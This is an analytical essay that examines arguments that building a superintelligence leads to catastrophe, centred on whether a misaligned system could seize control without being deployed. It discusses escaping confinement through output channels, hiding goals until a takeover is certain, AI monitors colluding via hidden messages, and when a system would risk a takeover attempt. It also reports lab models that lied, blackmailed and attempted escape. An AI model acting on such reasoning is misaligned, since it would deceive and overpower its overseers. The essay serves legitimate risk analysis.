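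On 31 March, in a note answering critics of the article, he summarised its message as saying that everyone will die if "anyone anywhere builds a sufficiently powerful AI". He kept the condition about present circumstances but left out "most likely". Readers were more likely to remember this shorter version, and the title of the later book is even shorter.

### Bensinger's five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether the argument had a canonical statement, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had already published an informal list of his basic reasons for expecting ruin, answered him in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Bensinger calls the structure artificial because, he says, people actually reach this conclusion by weighing many lines of evidence rather than by deduction. He published the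 piece without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it.

His argument is about AGI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Its five premises come to this:

1. Unless there is a breakthrough in alignment, such systems will by default want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
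2. Without such a breakthrough, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Early systems will be capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone, unless a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination prevents it.
4. If both breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, the first three premises make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
5. Both breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

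"Early" means within five years of the moment when a developer correctly realises that it could build such a system within a year.

Bensinger includes the step about developers in his premise on capability, which he divides into three claims: some early developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems; if some can, many will soon be able to; and if many can, some of them will do it. In support, he points out that other groups took less than ten years to match GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that plenty of incautious people think alignment is silly. So it seems to him "inevitable that someone will deploy powerful misaligned AGI" unless coordination or a pivotal use of AI prevents it.

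Bensinger's argument therefore still includes deployment, but he treats it as something that follows once there are enough developers. Carlsmith devoted a chapter to explaining why anyone would deploy such a system. Bensinger mentions only in a parenthesis that the very first developers' system might kill everyone, so his version depends much more on the number of developers than on what one undeployed system could do.

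### *The Problem* and the book

MIRI published *The Problem* between the TIME article and the book. Its thesis is that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In the essay, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

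The thesis and the number are different claims, because the number includes the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence at all. Leaving aside other ways for humanity to die out:

P(extinction) = P(somebody builds it) × P(extinction, if somebody builds it)

Neither probability on the right can be higher than 1, so if their product is above 0.9, each must be above 0.9. If they were equal, both would be about 95%. MIRI's leadership must therefore be very confident about both what developers will do and what a superintelligence would do. A reader who agreed that a superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, but thought there was only an even chance of one being built, would put the overall probability below 50%.

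MIRI is blunter than Bensinger about what happens to the first builder. It says that someone who builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't have an ASI; "rather, the ASI has you". The essay compares an ASI to a suicide bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and kills its maker along with everyone else. MIRI thinks it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. It adds that developers who recognise a system as dangerous still can't make it safe, and that if cautious projects halt, incautious ones can carry on.

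*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025) says that Yudkowsky and Soares see losing control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. The book's title gives only one condition, that somebody builds it. The full thesis, which the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped quotes, adds that the builders must use "anything remotely like current techniques" and rely on something like the present understanding of AI.

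Those conditions exclude, for example, a superintelligence that researchers build after fifty years of work on alignment, using a method nobody has thought of yet. The book can therefore argue both that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence and that the situation "is not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building it.

The authors don't claim to be certain either. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to a warning someone might give on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison, which would be fair even though people sometimes survive poison.

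### Two premises and four ways to survive

People outside MIRI often leave out deployment too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, identifies 14 instances of one argument, from 12 speakers. In this argument, AI becomes vastly more capable than people, pursues goals that don't fit human welfare, and tries to preserve itself and acquire resources. Most of the goals it might have leave no place for humans, so it displaces them. No step requires anyone to deploy the AI. In another argument, which the paper identifies six times, people can't control the AI because it is so much more intelligent than they are.

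The shortest careful version is by three philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. The authors then ask how people might survive the next few thousand years, and identify four main ways:

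- **Technical plateau:** The science is too hard, so nobody ever builds such systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would lead to them.
- **Alignment:** The systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

None of these is a decision not to deploy. Even the cultural plateau is a ban on research, meant to keep dangerous systems from existing. Cappelen and colleagues consider versions as extreme as outlawing programming languages.

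Oversight comes closer, since a developer who caught a system plotting against people during a test and switched it off would be deciding not to deploy it. But oversight depends on people being able to find and stop such systems, whereas Carlsmith was worried about people who can't bring themselves to give up a system that looks useful. The paper also covers some odder possibilities, including divine intervention, repeated good luck, and several misaligned systems that keep each other in check. It doesn't mention the possibility that people build extremely powerful systems and leave them unused.

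Keeping superintelligent systems out of use could easily be added as a fifth way to survive. Every developer would have to do it, and the systems would have to stay contained. Containing them is much the same problem as oversight, and getting every developer to agree is about as hard as agreeing on a ban. Leaving this option out therefore matters little over thousands of years. But it could matter over five or ten years, because a few developers might keep their systems out of use for that long and use the time to work on alignment.

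In one story, which the authors call the Crucial Scenario, a release does come before the catastrophe. In 2030 safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research. Ten years later a more powerful system is released, gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. The story is meant to show that preventing accidents might also prevent a ban. That point doesn't depend on the release, so the story is weak evidence about whether the authors think catastrophe requires one. They also discuss licensing rules under which companies could release only models that had passed a safety assessment. But they don't list such rules among the main ways to survive, and they suggest that people hoping for a ban may have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for accidents afterwards.

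Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of doom by multiplying the probabilities that each of the four ways of avoiding it fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is one in ten thousand. They also say that chances between 5% and 25% give a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316. Carlsmith's calculation has the same form but uses different steps. Adding a layer for non-deployment with a 50% chance of working would halve any of these totals.

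Their definition of doom covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This differs slightly from takeover. If AI systems ran the world's governments forever but left people largely free in their private lives, that would count as survival.

Cappelen and colleagues also ask people who doubt the danger for a convincing story of how humanity survives. Usually it is the doubters who ask for a convincing story, of how AI could destroy humanity, and then find it far-fetched. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a response in the same journal, welcomes this reversal as a "refreshing new perspective". In the debate about deployment, the reversal means that anyone who expects developers to keep dangerous systems unused would have to explain how the developers would manage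 it.

### The argument in numbered premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in quite the following way, but together they support it:

1. People can build a superintelligence with methods something like today's.
2. Somebody will do so unless something stops everyone. If the leading developers refrain, others will build it.
3. A superintelligence that people build with such methods will be misaligned, badly enough to seek power over them.
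4. A misaligned superintelligence will take control once it is running, even if nobody deploys it.
5. That takeover will be a catastrophe.
6. So there will be a catastrophe unless something stops everyone from building a superintelligence.

Premise 4 can be called the takeover claim, and the second sentence of premise 2 the replacement claim. The authors usually make the two claims together, but they have different roles in the argument.

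If the takeover claim is true, the first superintelligence is enough to cause catastrophe, whether its builder meant to release it, sell it or just study it, and whether or not anyone else was close to building one. If only one company could build a superintelligence, and its directors believed the claim, they could protect everyone by cancelling the project. MIRI doesn't expect that to work because of the replacement claim, which holds that cancelling would only delay a superintelligence until somebody else built one.

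If the replacement claim is true and the takeover claim is false, a superintelligence can do no serious harm until somebody deploys it. More builders would still mean more people who might deploy one. If, for illustration, Yudkowsky's leading developer and five followers each had an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the rest, the chance that all six would hold back would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In reality developers watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the danger still grows with the number of builders. This is an incentive argument in which deployment has become close to certain, and it is roughly the one Bensinger gives.

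The two claims together determine what would have to happen to prevent a catastrophe, if nobody has solved alignment:

| | Others would build it | Nobody else would build it |
|---|---|---|
| **It takes control without deployment** | Something has to stop everyone from building | The leading developers have to refrain from building |
| **It can do serious harm only after deployment** | Every builder has to refrain from deploying | The leading developers have to refrain from deploying |

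### Why people would build it

People who make the sufficiency argument don't need to explain why anyone would deploy a misaligned superintelligence, but they still have to explain why anyone would build one. In this argument, the incentives that Carlsmith described therefore bear on the decision to build rather than the decision to deploy.

Cappelen and colleagues list three obstacles to a ban on research. There is no general agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival, governments and companies are strongly tempted to develop it, and they are in a race in which each could gain enormously while everyone shares the risk. Carlsmith gave almost the same reasons for expecting people to deploy dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues predict that even if a superintelligence left Earth without harming anyone, the companies would go back to work and try to build one they could exploit.

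The sufficiency argument is in one respect easier to support, because showing that people have reasons to build a superintelligence is easier than showing that they would deploy one they had grounds to fear. *The Problem* begins by observing that the leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. Carlsmith was already 80% confident in the incentives to build the less powerful systems he considered.

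If the decision that matters is whether to build a superintelligence, developers have to make it with only theory and the behaviour of weaker systems to go on, whereas they could test a finished system before deciding whether to deploy it. Deception also becomes less important. In Carlsmith's account, a scheming system has to look safe so that people will deploy it. A superintelligence that could take control from inside the laboratory wouldn't need their approval, though it might still hide its intentions so that nobody switched it off before it was ready.

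The objection from self-preservation also applies here, and more strongly. Someone who deploys a dangerous system may have misread the tests, but anybody who accepted the whole sufficiency argument would know that building a superintelligence was suicidal. So the argument requires builders who reject at least part of it, or who think that refusing would make no difference. Many people plainly reject it. In TIME, Yudkowsky described researchers in the second group, who expect a catastrophe but keep working because they think somebody else would take their place.

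A superintelligence might also be built without anyone deciding to build one. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, since nobody can calculate in advance where the thresholds are. A company could train a slightly better model than its last one, for ordinary commercial reasons, and find out afterwards that it had made a superintelligence. Fear of a superintelligence wouldn't stop these developers, because they wouldn't know they were about to create one.

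### The premise about misalignment

Both arguments depend on some version of premise 3. If superintelligent systems reliably had the goals their developers intended, their ability to escape from a laboratory and people's eagerness to deploy them would hardly affect the risk of takeover.

MIRI's version is stronger than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's is only about practical alignment, which people can improve by restricting what a system does. MIRI doesn't think such restrictions would contain a superintelligence, so in its version the outcome depends almost entirely on the system's goals. Carlsmith gave his premise a 40% probability, while MIRI's overall figure implies more than 90% for premises 3, 4 and 5 taken together.

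Thorstad thinks that arguments like these need more support for the claim that artificial agents are likely to have goals that would lead them to disempower humanity permanently. He finds that formal results by Turner and colleagues about power-seeking most naturally support a different claim, which he calls Shutdown Avoidance. It holds that an agent with such goals will probably resist being switched off. This would help to answer someone who proposes switching off such a system, but it assumes that the system has those goals. Rory Svarc raised a related objection to Cappelen and colleagues, suggesting that the usefulness of power for almost any goal may not be enough to establish the argument's conclusion. They discuss this suggestion in their published reply.

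These objections apply to both arguments, so they can't settle which is better. In one respect they weaken the sufficiency argument more, because MIRI is much more confident in its conclusion.

### Enough, or very likely?

These authors claim that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods makes catastrophe very likely. They write "most likely result", "expected outcome" and "very likely", and Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that their title isn't a statement of certainty. None of them claims that building one is strictly sufficient for catastrophe, which would mean that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 1 once somebody had built it.

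That leaves open whether deployment matters. The probability of catastrophe after somebody builds a superintelligence has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(deployed) × P(catastrophe, if deployed) + P(not deployed) × P(catastrophe, if not deployed)

It can be fair to warn that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will probably die, whether or not the danger depends on deployment. If builders are 95% likely to deploy it, and it causes a catastrophe 95% of the time when deployed but is otherwise harmless, the chance of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If builders are only 10% likely to deploy it, but it is 95% likely to cause a catastrophe either way, the chance is 95%. A rule against deployment that everybody obeyed would remove all of the danger in the first case but none of it in the second.

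MIRI gives reasons to believe both stories. It says that people build AI to change the world and so give it the access it needs, which is a reason to expect deployment. Only the takeover claim supports the stronger conclusion that deciding not to deploy would make little difference.

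## Whether a misaligned superintelligence would take control without being deployed

The takeover claim is that a misaligned superintelligence would take control once it was running, even if nobody deployed it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The takeover claim is an answer to the second of these questions. It also depends on the third, because the system would have to overpower the world as it is by then, with whatever defences people have built.

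### From a channel to control

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that, to take control, a very capable system would need only a "medium-bandwidth" channel for affecting the world, which presumably means something like a text conversation rather than a single yes or no. He claims that the system would then have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power, and that it would no longer depend on human infrastructure.

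Infrastructure matters because an AI system starts out dependent on people. They make its chips, supply its electricity, and can switch it off if they realise they should. To take control, a system would first have to get people or other machines to do things for it, and avoid alarming anyone until it no longer needed people. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned system to give no sign of its real goals until it is nearly certain to win.

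Yudkowsky remarks that an AI much smarter than the people who look at its outputs could probably take control through those outputs alone, even without an internet connection. Part of his reason is that developers train these systems on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a system could work out a lot about its readers and the computers it runs on.

He makes this remark while discussing training. A developer can't make a dangerous system safe by letting it act, checking whether it has killed or deceived anyone, and correcting it if it has. Training has to happen while a misaligned system would still be harmless, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to a level of ability where misalignment would be fatal.

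The same problem affects testing. Testers get much of their evidence by reading a system's outputs, and if Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence only needs people to read its outputs in order to take control. Testing it before deployment would then carry much of the risk of deploying it.

Yudkowsky thinks that confining an AI, or "boxing" it, works only for relatively weak systems, because the people guarding it are "not secure systems". He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees correct plans for an air conditioner but can't tell why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics nobody knows yet. People also understand their own minds poorly, so a guard might watch a superintelligence's strategy unfold without seeing why it worked. He allows that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at something as simple as noughts and crosses.

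There is little direct evidence about any of this. According to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky once bet someone $20 against nothing that, playing an AI in a private chat, he could persuade them to let him out of the box, and he won. A player with $20 at stake has much less reason to refuse than a guard who believes that everyone's life depends on the answer, but a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

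### Five examples of a first critical try

If the takeover succeeds, people don't get to try again. Yudkowsky returned to this point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where he suggests calling the problem "irretrievability" because so many people had misunderstood "one try". One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio so that they could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In 1982 an update for the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, so NASA couldn't correct the mistake and never regained contact.

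*AGI Ruin* gives five examples of systems for which alignment would have to be right the first time. They come to this:

| Example | What the system is clever enough to do | What its developers have authorised |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build a technology powerful enough to kill everyone | Building that technology |
| (b) | Build the same technology, get online and find a human helper | Neither the internet access nor the project |
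| (c) | Get online and build something smarter than itself on computers it has broken into | None of this |
| (d) | Manipulate people as if they were machines | Possibly a two-way channel to a human, possibly not even that |
| (e) | Improve itself until it can do (b) or (d) | Nothing in particular |

Only (a) starts from explicit authorisation. It is close to Carlsmith's story, but with a more powerful system, because somebody has given a dangerous job to an AI they wrongly trusted. Examples (b) and (c) are what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. In (d), the system might not have to break out of anything, since a tester who chats with it for good reasons has already given it a two-way channel. Example (e) means that developers could correctly find a system too weak for a takeover and still be in danger, because it could then make itself more capable.

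In all five examples, the system is smart enough by stipulation, so it is hard to deny that it would be dangerous. The examples leave open how far beyond human ability a system must be to fit one of the descriptions.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) places the first critical try at the point when AI systems first have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people are safe only if the systems choose not to try. People may not know when they have reached this point.

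He also explains that a first critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the water almost certainly isn't poisoned.

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI systems could have a decisive advantage. One system might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to do so by coordinating. Many might also seek power separately, perhaps after escaping from laboratories in different countries, until people could no longer contain them all.

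The takeover claim is mostly about one system acting alone. Carlsmith thinks a coordinated takeover is harder to rule out, but he mainly has in mind a world that relies on AI agents for cybersecurity, supervising other AI and running armies, which is deployment on an enormous scale. He doesn't think a single system is bound to become capable of taking over alone, and he wants people to prevent that by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system.

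### What "built" has to mean

How plausible the book's title is depends on what has happened to the system after its training.

A trained system that nobody runs is a file of numbers, and it wouldn't take control unless someone stole it or decided to run it after all. But developers can't easily produce a superintelligence without running it. A system that became superintelligent during reinforcement learning would have been running before anyone could put it in storage.

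In another hypothetical case, a system runs in complete isolation and produces only mathematical proofs. People give it a theorem, and it sends a proof to a simple mechanical checker, which reports whether the proof is valid. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that AI computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. It also points out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation.

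With this arrangement the system has very little room to mislead anyone. The checker will reject every proof of a false theorem, so an acceptance can be trusted. A rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the system can withhold a proof it could have found. The operators would have to report every answer at a fixed time, so that the delay carried no information, and destroy the proof unread. If a mathematician studied the proof, the system would be producing outputs that humans look at, and Yudkowsky's warning would apply.

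The takeover claim looks false for this system, but Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that the system is also useless, as they do about an AI sealed in concrete. In their supplement, they imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to get miraculous new technology from it. She would have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI could in effect act in the world through her. They conclude that people lose the safety of a sealed system as soon as they let it affect the world enough to be useful.

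The example of the isolated prover suggests that this is slightly too strong. Reliable confirmation that critical software meets its specification could be very valuable, though someone would still have to get the specification right. But it would not cure cancer, and companies aren't spending their money to build a machine that can only give such confirmation.

If only the developer's own staff use a superintelligence, many people still read what it writes, run its code and let it help train other models, so the takeover claim applies in full. The claim also applies to a public assistant, which can talk to millions more people but may have less access to the developer's own computers. However, a public assistant has already been deployed, so that case doesn't show what would happen without deployment.

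So "built" has to mean "run, with some channel to people or machines". The premise becomes:

*A misaligned superintelligence will take control once somebody runs it with some channel to people or machines, even if nobody deploys it.*

This concedes that people could still choose to stay safe from a superintelligence after building it, by leaving it switched off or connecting it only to a proof checker. The concession is small in practice, because developers give a system some kind of channel to the outside world long before they decide whether to deploy it. The supplement adds that AI companies train their systems on internet-connected computers, and that their limits on what AI-written code can do often fail.

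But the revised premise also narrows the disagreement with Carlsmith. He already counts a system that does useful work for its developer's staff as deployed, so he can agree that such a system might be dangerous without a public release. The remaining disagreement is about a system that developers are still training or testing, which has some contact with people and machines but which nobody has given a position of influence.

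Let D be the level of ability at which a misaligned system could take control after deployment, and L the level at which it could do so from inside the laboratory, during training or testing. L will normally be higher, because deployment gives a system more means of taking control. A system between D and L is dangerous only if it is deployed, the situation that mainly worried Carlsmith. Above L, the decision to deploy makes little difference. In these terms, the takeover claim is that even the first superintelligence would be above L.

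A critic can deny that, or claim only that L is higher than MIRI thinks. If L is high enough, the claim will be false of the first superintelligences but true of later ones.

### Gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI capabilities to grow gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve on a graph of British economic output. If AI is similar, people will notice that something enormous is happening while they still have time to prepare.

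In June 2022 Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He complained that Yudkowsky often treats the claim that alignment must be right on the first critical try as if it meant that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano expected people to learn a lot by trial and error on weaker systems, which could give warning of trouble and help with defence. The researcher Sam Marks added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it.

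Yudkowsky's 2026 essay denies that he ever meant that people could learn nothing. His complaint is that they won't learn enough. NASA had flown earlier space probes, understood the relevant physics and tested its equipment on the ground, and it still lost the $813 million Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. He also points out that the German army invaded France in 1940 one battalion after another, which is as gradual as anyone could ask, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between battalions. (Some readers corrected his account of the Maginot Line, though they didn't think the errors were fatal to his argument.)

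The moon landing, which Carlsmith mentions, is a spaceflight example that supports the other side. People got it right on the first attempt because they had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. Neither example shows how similar a weak AI system is to a superintelligence.

Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems that could kill everyone. He guesses that they assume a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky does think fast gains are likely, but his essay has an argument that doesn't need them. You can't find out whether somebody can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, even if they don't get any smarter in between, because they can tell when stealing is worth it. A misaligned system could likewise improve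 smoothly and still start behaving differently once it could take control.

That seems like the right reply to a complaint about a clean break, but it doesn't show that studying weaker systems is of little use.

Christiano and Marks can accept that a superintelligence would have new incentives to misbehave and still expect researchers to learn how such systems form their goals, which training methods fail, and how to detect a system that is hiding something.

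Several commenters on *Irretrievability* concluded that the dispute is about quantities. Marks, for instance, thinks each new level of ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially. Suppose there are five dangerous steps before people can hand the problem to trustworthy AI systems. If each has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If preparation halves the danger at each step, the chance rises to about 77%. Yudkowsky would put the danger at each step far higher and the benefit of preparation far lower, but the essay's reasons aren't precise enough to settle either number.

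*AGI Ruin* gives some reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky guesses that deliberate deception will appear about midway through the problems of superintelligence, so around half of them would first appear after it. He also argues from evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception in a late burst of rapid progress. Human evolution is a single case, and Kraus replies that it had no engineers who could pause it, check how things were going and make changes.

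The size of each improvement also matters. If systems improve in small steps, developers will probably build some that fall between D and L, where refusing to deploy them would help. If they improve in very large steps, developers could go straight from a system that is harmless even when deployed to one that can take over from the laboratory. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make present calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. That would be a reason to expect large steps.

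Christiano objects that the world will be better defended by the time a superintelligence exists, which raises L, and that the system is less likely to be misaligned. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat today's world.

### Warning shots

In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," meaning that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. This follows easily from the takeover claim, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who expected the warnings to come from weaker systems. Those warnings would be useful only if people acted on them.

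They think there have already been plenty of warnings from weaker systems, and that people mostly dismissed them. By August 2025, models had lied, resorted to blackmail and tried to escape from their servers in laboratory tests. The models did so only some of the time and in contrived situations, so it was easy to find reasons not to worry. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't do a tenth of the damage, and they expect each slightly more competent escape attempt to seem like nothing new.

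People might draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the real danger was bad people and that the companies should hurry to build better defences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID. Nobody knows whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but governments could have banned the riskiest research on viruses because of the possibility alone, and they didn't.

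Kraus thinks they are too quick to assume that society will reach superintelligence without recognizing the danger. Job losses, scams and autonomous weapons could all cause alarm before then, and he says their claim that humanity responds badly to shocks would take a separate book to support. The response since their page appeared has been mixed. OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders test its models during training, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

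This matters because ignored warnings won't improve people's defences, and L will stay the same. It doesn't bear directly on whether a superintelligence could take control.

### Physical resources and time

Kraus writes that "intelligence is not the same as power". The book tells a long story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developers and eventually takes over the world. Kraus sees each obstacle Sable overcomes as a place where people could have stopped it, by taking warning signs seriously or improving security at AI companies and biological laboratories. In the story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and nobody ever suspects that an AI is responsible for what is happening.

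The story is also a poor test of the claim about deployment, because hundreds of companies are using Sable. Kraus mentions that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic mathematician has since proved the hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. According to Mills, the company's strongest models are still short of superintelligence, so a system can evidently have this ability without being superintelligent.

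Even without better security, a superintelligence might need a long time to develop the means to overpower humanity. Machines can in principle think thousands of times faster than people, but thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. Suppose a project would take human researchers eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results. A system that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about three days but would still have to wait two years for the results.

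Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments. It would learn more from existing data, rely on simulations, allow for what it was still unsure about, and use its first experiments to make later ones faster. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time but doubts it would make everything easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

This objection makes deployment more important, because a deployed system might already have money, equipment and people who do what it recommends. A system in testing would have to acquire these without anyone noticing, and the longer that took, the more chances its developers would have to catch it. So the need for physical resources raises L more than it raises D. The objection would refute the takeover claim altogether only if no amount of intelligence could make up for a poor starting position,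 and Kraus doesn't claim that.

### Rival AI systems

There could be billions of capable AI agents by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and Kraus suggests they might help stop it. Companies could also use cheap, fast models to watch a more powerful one for signs of plotting. If ten monitors each missed 20% of plots, and their mistakes were independent, all ten would miss only about one plot in ten million. If the monitors all made the same mistakes, or cooperated with the system they were watching, ten would be no better than one.

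Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs assigned to oversee a misaligned superintelligence to cooperate with it. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also in the supplement, compares this arrangement to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children might reward informers from a chest of treasure, until the sociopaths realised they could take the chest. *AGI Ruin* predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because humans couldn't take part in the superintelligences' agreements.

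The supplement supports this with evidence that models can already send one another hidden messages, even when developers have trained them separately. This shows that models have one means of colluding, but not that they would try to. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent large-scale collusion, because plotting would be risky if even a fraction of the monitors were honest.

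Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks rival systems could stop any AI from being able to take over alone, but people would then depend on the rivals, which might be able to take over together. People could make this less likely by preventing the systems from communicating secretly, and by relying partly on humans and on simpler tools that have no goals of their own. He expects these measures to help with systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but to be difficult with much more capable ones.

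Rival systems can protect people from an undeployed superintelligence only if they are strong enough and already in use. If one developer is far ahead, there may be no system outside the company comparable to its newest model. How much the objection raises L for a single system therefore depends on how strong the rival systems in use are. The objection also doesn't remove the separate danger of a group of systems acting together.

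### A system that expects to fail

A misaligned system might understand all these obstacles and decide that an attempt to take control would fail. Suppose it values lasting control at 100, continued cooperation at 10, and getting caught at 0. Attempting a takeover would be its better option only if the chance of success were above 10%. A system in a secure laboratory might well estimate a lower chance and keep cooperating.

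MIRI thinks a misaligned superintelligence would wait before trying to take control. *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes Bostrom's standard picture, in which a superintelligence never attempts a takeover that humans might detect and stop. Yudkowsky likewise imagines a system that waits to act until another month of growing more capable would gain it almost nothing.

But waiting is risky for the system, because the developer may retrain it or replace it with a successor that has other goals. If the system in the example expected this to happen next month, cooperation might be worth only 1 to it, and it would do better to attempt a takeover if the chance of success were above 1%. Attempts made at such low odds would mostly fail, and the failures would give people some of the warning that Christiano hopes for.

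One reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether an AI would also have only one try. Another replied that both sides in a war have this problem, and that the winner only has to make fewer mistakes than the loser. The same reader doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to permanently prevent later ones. If that is right, humanity has to stop every takeover attempt by misaligned systems, because a single success would give them control.

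If this objection is right, a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't take control as soon as it was running, but it might still be unsafe to keep. A system that couldn't yet take control from inside the laboratory would have a reason to be useful, behave well in tests and get itself deployed. Its developers would then face the decision Carlsmith described.

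## Whether others would build it if the first developers refrained

The replacement claim is that somebody else would build a superintelligence if the leading developers refrained. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supports it by forecasting that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. He expects weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, to become able to build a dangerous system, because chips are widespread and published methods keep getting more efficient.

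He doesn't explain how he arrived at five actors or two years, and he uses other intervals in the same list. He imagines Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accuses of disdaining all talk of AGI safety, destroying the world six months after the leading actor could have done so. If somebody stopped Facebook, an "eager open-source collaborative" might do it a year later. So the forecast is probably best read as "a handful of others, within a few years". It also covers only what these actors would be able to do, and all five could decide against building anything that might destroy the world.

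Carlsmith expects more developers to become able to build APS systems over time, which is a milder claim than Yudkowsky's. He gives no number or deadline and concludes only that a careless developer becomes more likely, whereas Yudkowsky is confident there will be one. Carlsmith also allows that active efforts might prevent the spread, while Yudkowsky thinks only a worldwide halt to progress would.

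### Six developers

Suppose six developers can build a superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of going ahead in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none goes ahead is 0.9⁶, or 53%, in one year and 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, over three years. If they all make the same decision, the chance is the same as for a single developer, which is 90% in one year and 73% over three.

| Who might build it | Chance that somebody does within a year | Within three years |
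|---|---|---|
| Six developers at 10% a year each, deciding independently | 47% | 85% |
| The same six, all deciding alike | 10% | 27% |
| Five developers, after the leader drops out for good | 41% | 79% |
| Six developers at 5% a year each, deciding independently | 26% | 60% |

The row with five developers illustrates the replacement claim. If the leader gives up its project completely, the chance of a superintelligence within three years falls only from 85% to 79%. Halving every developer's chance reduces the overall chance far more than removing one company does.

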